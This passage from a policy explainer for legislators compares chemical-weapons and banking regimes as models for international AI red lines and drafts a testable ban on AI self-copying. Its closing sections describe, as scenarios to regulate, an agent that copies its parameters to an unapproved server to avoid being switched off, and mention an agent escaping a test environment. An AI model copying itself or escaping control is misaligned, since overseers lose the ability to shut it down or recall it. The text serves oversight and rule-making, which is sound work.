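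The leaders who signed the Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asked UN members to explore an institution of this type. Inspectors would need access to commercial secrets and perhaps to military computing centres, which several governments would refuse. A parliament would receive independent findings, but it would also have to check how its government voted in the new body and whether it let the inspectors in.

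### What the Chemical Weapons Convention shows

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 member states to develop, produce, keep or use chemical weapons under any circumstances. Many chemicals also have peaceful uses, so the convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

The convention also uses quantity thresholds to determine which plants governments must declare and which ones inspectors may visit. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks but can also be made into mustard gas. A government must declare any plant that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne of it a year, and inspectors may visit if the plant exceeds ten tonnes. The ban itself has no minimum quantity, so even a gram of mustard gas made for a weapon is illegal.

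Each state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must make the banned acts crimes and set up a national authority. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

Verification worked less well against a government that cheated. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but the organisation had no means of stopping the attacks. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

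Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy the combination of an absolute ban and thresholds that only trigger declarations and visits. A compute threshold would be suitable for triggering declarations and visits, even though it is a poor measure of danger.

The comparison with chemical weapons fails on inspection, because AI models are easier to copy and change than chemicals. Inspectors can weigh a drum of thiodiglycol and watch workers destroy it. A model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive, and every copy works as well as the original, so destroying one proves little. A user can also give a model new abilities after the inspectors have left, while a chemical keeps the same properties. The industries' incentives differ too. Chemical companies largely supported the convention, but weapons were a marginal part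 of their business, whereas an AI developer's most capable model is usually its main product.

### What the Basel banking standards show

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has spread common numbers around the world without a treaty. Its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 it agreed on a minimum amount of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything:

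minimum capital = 8% × assets weighted by risk

Under the 1988 rules, €100 million of loans to companies counted in full and €100 million of home mortgages counted for half. A bank with both had weighted assets of €150 million and needed €12 million in capital. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard through their own laws and regulations.

Since 2012, bank supervisors from other member countries have graded how faithfully each member of the Basel Committee applies its capital standards. In 2014 they judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant". The grade carried no fine, but it gave legislators an outside assessment of their law, which no parliament has for AI.

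The committee later let large banks use internal models to weigh their risks. In 2013 it found that banks judging the same assets could report capital ratios as much as 2 percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. In 2017 it limited how far these models could reduce a bank's capital requirement. An AI threshold would produce similarly inconsistent results if each developer measured its models in its own way.

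AI lacks several things that made the Basel approach work. Banks keep audited accounts in money, but there is no common unit for measuring how much an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon. A government can refuse a licence to a foreign bank whose home country ignores the standards, while a foreign AI model can reach users over the internet without its developer opening a local branch. The Basel committee was also able to tighten its rules after the 2008 financial crisis exposed weaknesses, but governments might not get the chance to correct weak AI rules after an engineered pandemic.

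### What parliamentarians have asked for

Parliamentarians have supported common rules without choosing between the five routes. On 17 October 2024, the IPU's assembly unanimously adopted the resolution *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy*. The resolution expresses concern that the world has no agreed framework for AI and calls on parliaments to contribute to global standards. It also asks any initiative to recognise national sovereignty and insists that all countries take part equally, with an active role for the Global South. Those conditions would be easiest to meet with shared definitions and hardest with an inspecting body.

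In the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries went further and called on governments and companies to agree rapidly on red lines. They did not name any, and none of their 13 recommendations is for parliaments to draft or test one. The closest is for national dialogues to define "shared values and ethical boundaries".

The IPU motion of April 2026 calls on parliaments to carry out those 13 recommendations and help develop international norms, but it does not mention red lines. A standing committee adopted it, so it has less weight than the unanimous resolution. So although a conference of parliamentarians has demanded red lines, nobody has given parliaments a task or a deadline for pursuing them.

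Parliaments have some power over the outcome. Speakers at UN meetings in Geneva in July 2026 noted that parliaments turn international commitments into national law and approve the money for them (IPU, 2026). A government that promises to fund a shared testing laboratory normally needs its parliament to vote for the budget, and members can make their approval depend on receiving the laboratory's results. Many members would need expert help to use those results, as the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) reports.

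### What the companies told UK legislators

Microsoft and Meta gave evidence to the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft answered "Absolutely" when asked whether the companies would welcome more harmonised global standards, according to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). She said harmonised standards would be easier for Microsoft, and that a patchwork of approaches might fail to address the safety and human rights risks everyone was trying to solve.

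Meta's Rob Sherman was more cautious. He said consistency across borders "makes our lives easier", since Meta does not build separate models for the UK, France and the United States. But he then praised informal cooperation between governments at AI summits, acknowledging that this was a little different from the legislation he had been asked about. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that both witnesses welcomed harmonised standards, but that Sherman did not call for binding global treaties.

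Both companies openly admitted that they have an interest in a single set of rules, but that does not make their argument wrong. Badanes pointed out that large companies would cope with fragmentation anyway, and smaller competitors may suffer more. If ten countries each require an assessment costing $200,000, the total of $2 million is trivial for Microsoft but is 40% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $5 million a year.

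The companies' interest matters more when governments choose the content of the rules. Badanes suggested the G7's Hiroshima approach as a possible base and said Microsoft had modelled much of its work on it. A company naturally prefers a common standard that it already follows, especially a voluntary one. The IPU's 2024 resolution warned that big technology companies had lobbied extensively for rules that may mainly benefit them. When a company supports harmonisation, members can ask which existing national duties it wants to keep and which it wants removed.

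Sherman's evidence also gives a reason not to rely on harmonisation alone. UK data protection law gives people a right to see the information a company holds about them. Meta built tools to comply with that law and similar ones elsewhere, then offered them worldwide. A strict national rule can therefore improve practice in other countries without any agreement, at least when a company finds it convenient to offer the same product everywhere.

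### Objections to harmonised rules

Common rules may end up only as strict as the least willing participant will accept. Suppose ten governments must agree unanimously on a deadline for reporting loss of control of a model. If nine would accept three days but the tenth insists on 15, the common deadline will be 15 days.

The usual answer is to set a minimum and let countries go further. The Basel standards do this, and Switzerland requires more than the minimum capital from its largest banks. A common minimum can also protect stricter countries. The London experts worried that AI companies might avoid regions with strict red lines and start a race to the bottom. That would be harder if every region had the same minimum. A legislator should therefore check whether a proposed text allows stricter national law. If it doesn't, the common rule is also a maximum, and the objection is much stronger.

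Harmonisation may also spread the values of powerful states. A dozen rich countries wrote the 1988 Basel standard, and most of the countries that later adopted it had no part in drafting it. A country might similarly have to accept another's balance between privacy and policing to keep access to the best AI models.

Limiting common rules to harms that almost everyone rejects, such as engineered pandemics, would reduce this danger. So would giving more countries the means to check claims for themselves. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that all countries should get the chance to develop, test and use AI as they see fit. Xinhua reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Chips alone would not give a country access to a company's unreleased model, so a treaty would have to grant that access separately.

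A third problem is that legal rules can become outdated. They often use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the real concern, as a compute threshold stands in for danger. When technology changes, the proxy can stop tracking that concern while the rule stays in force. The Institute for Law & AI's page *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this "governance misspecification".

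The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial remedy, because its ban is in the main text and its lists of chemicals are in an annex that is easier to amend. After a 2018 attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, member states agreed in November 2019 to add that family of chemicals to the strictest list, and the change took effect in June 2020. About two years would be slow for updating a list of AI tests, but it is far quicker than negotiating a new treaty.

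### A checklist for a proposed limit

A committee can put the same six questions to any proposed red line or risk threshold, whichever route produced it:

1. Is the wording testable? Two competent people with the same evidence should reach the same answer.
2. Who measures? The text should name the tester and the method, and say who pays.
3. Who verifies? Somebody independent of both the developer and the tester should be able to check the result.
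4. What follows a breach? The text should state what must stop, how quickly, and who can allow it to start again.
5. How do governments update it? They should be able to change the test without reopening the ban.
6. Does parliament receive the results? The text should give a date and a format.

A proposal can pass the first question and fail the rest. For example, a ban on letting AI alone launch nuclear weapons is fairly clear, but nuclear-armed states are unlikely to show foreign inspectors their launch systems. The ban might still be worth having as a political promise, as long as nobody mistakes it for a verified one.

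### Turning a draft into a usable red line

The London experts considered it an unacceptable risk for AI systems to try to copy themselves. A first draft of a ban might read, "AI systems must never replicate themselves."

This draft is not yet testable. Companies routinely run thousands of copies of a model to serve customers, and software often starts the extra copies automatically. The harmful case is copying to a computer that the operator (whoever runs the system) has not approved. The draft also puts the duty on the AI system, which no court can fine, so the duty has to fall on the developer or the operator instead.

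Measurement requires a standard test. Before release, testers could place the model in an isolated network, give it the means to copy itself and a reason to do so, such as a message that it will soon be switched off, and record what it does. If a model makes no copy in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate in such situations is below about 0.1%. But if agents met similar situations 10,000 times a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly ten copies a day. The rule therefore also needs duties that apply after release.

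A national authority could check compliance by repeating some of the trials and reading the developer's logs. The consequence of a breach should be immediate, because a copy of the model on an unknown computer may be impossible to recall. Governments can keep the test in an annex so they can replace it when models learn to recognise it. Parliament can receive the numbers of tests and failures publicly and the sensitive details privately.

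With these changes, the finished wording could be:

> 1. Self-copying means that an AI system transfers, to a computer that its operator has not approved in writing, enough of its own parameters to run the model.
> 2. No developer may release a frontier model, or use it as an agent outside an isolated test network, until a licensed independent laboratory has completed the test in the annex without observing self-copying.
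> 3. The national authority shall repeat part of every test and may inspect the developer's records. Other member states may send observers.
> 4. A developer or operator that learns of self-copying outside a test shall stop using the model as an agent and inform the authority within 24 hours. It may resume only with the authority's written consent. National law shall set penalties.
> 5. The annex shall define "frontier model" and the test. Member states shall review it every year. A change takes effect after 90 days unless one-third of member states object.
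> 6. The authority shall report to parliament every six months on tests, failures, suspensions and consents to resume, and shall give confidential details to a committee that parliament chooses.

Trying the wording on particular cases shows what it covers.

| Case | Result under the finished wording |
|---|---|
| Software starts 50 extra copies on approved servers because demand has risen | Allowed |
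| An agent rents a server and moves its parameters there to avoid being switched off | Self-copying; use as an agent must stop within 24 hours |
| Criminals steal the parameters and run the model themselves | Outside this rule; theft and security laws apply |
| An agent breaks into another company's computers but leaves its parameters where they are | Outside this rule |

The last case resembles the attack on Hugging Face, so a government that wanted to prevent another one would need a separate rule on escapes from test environments. The finished wording also remains weak for open-weight models. A developer could pass the test and publish the parameters, and a user could then retrain the model to copy itself. As the operator, that user would have to report the copying, but an authority would be unlikely to find a user who didn't.
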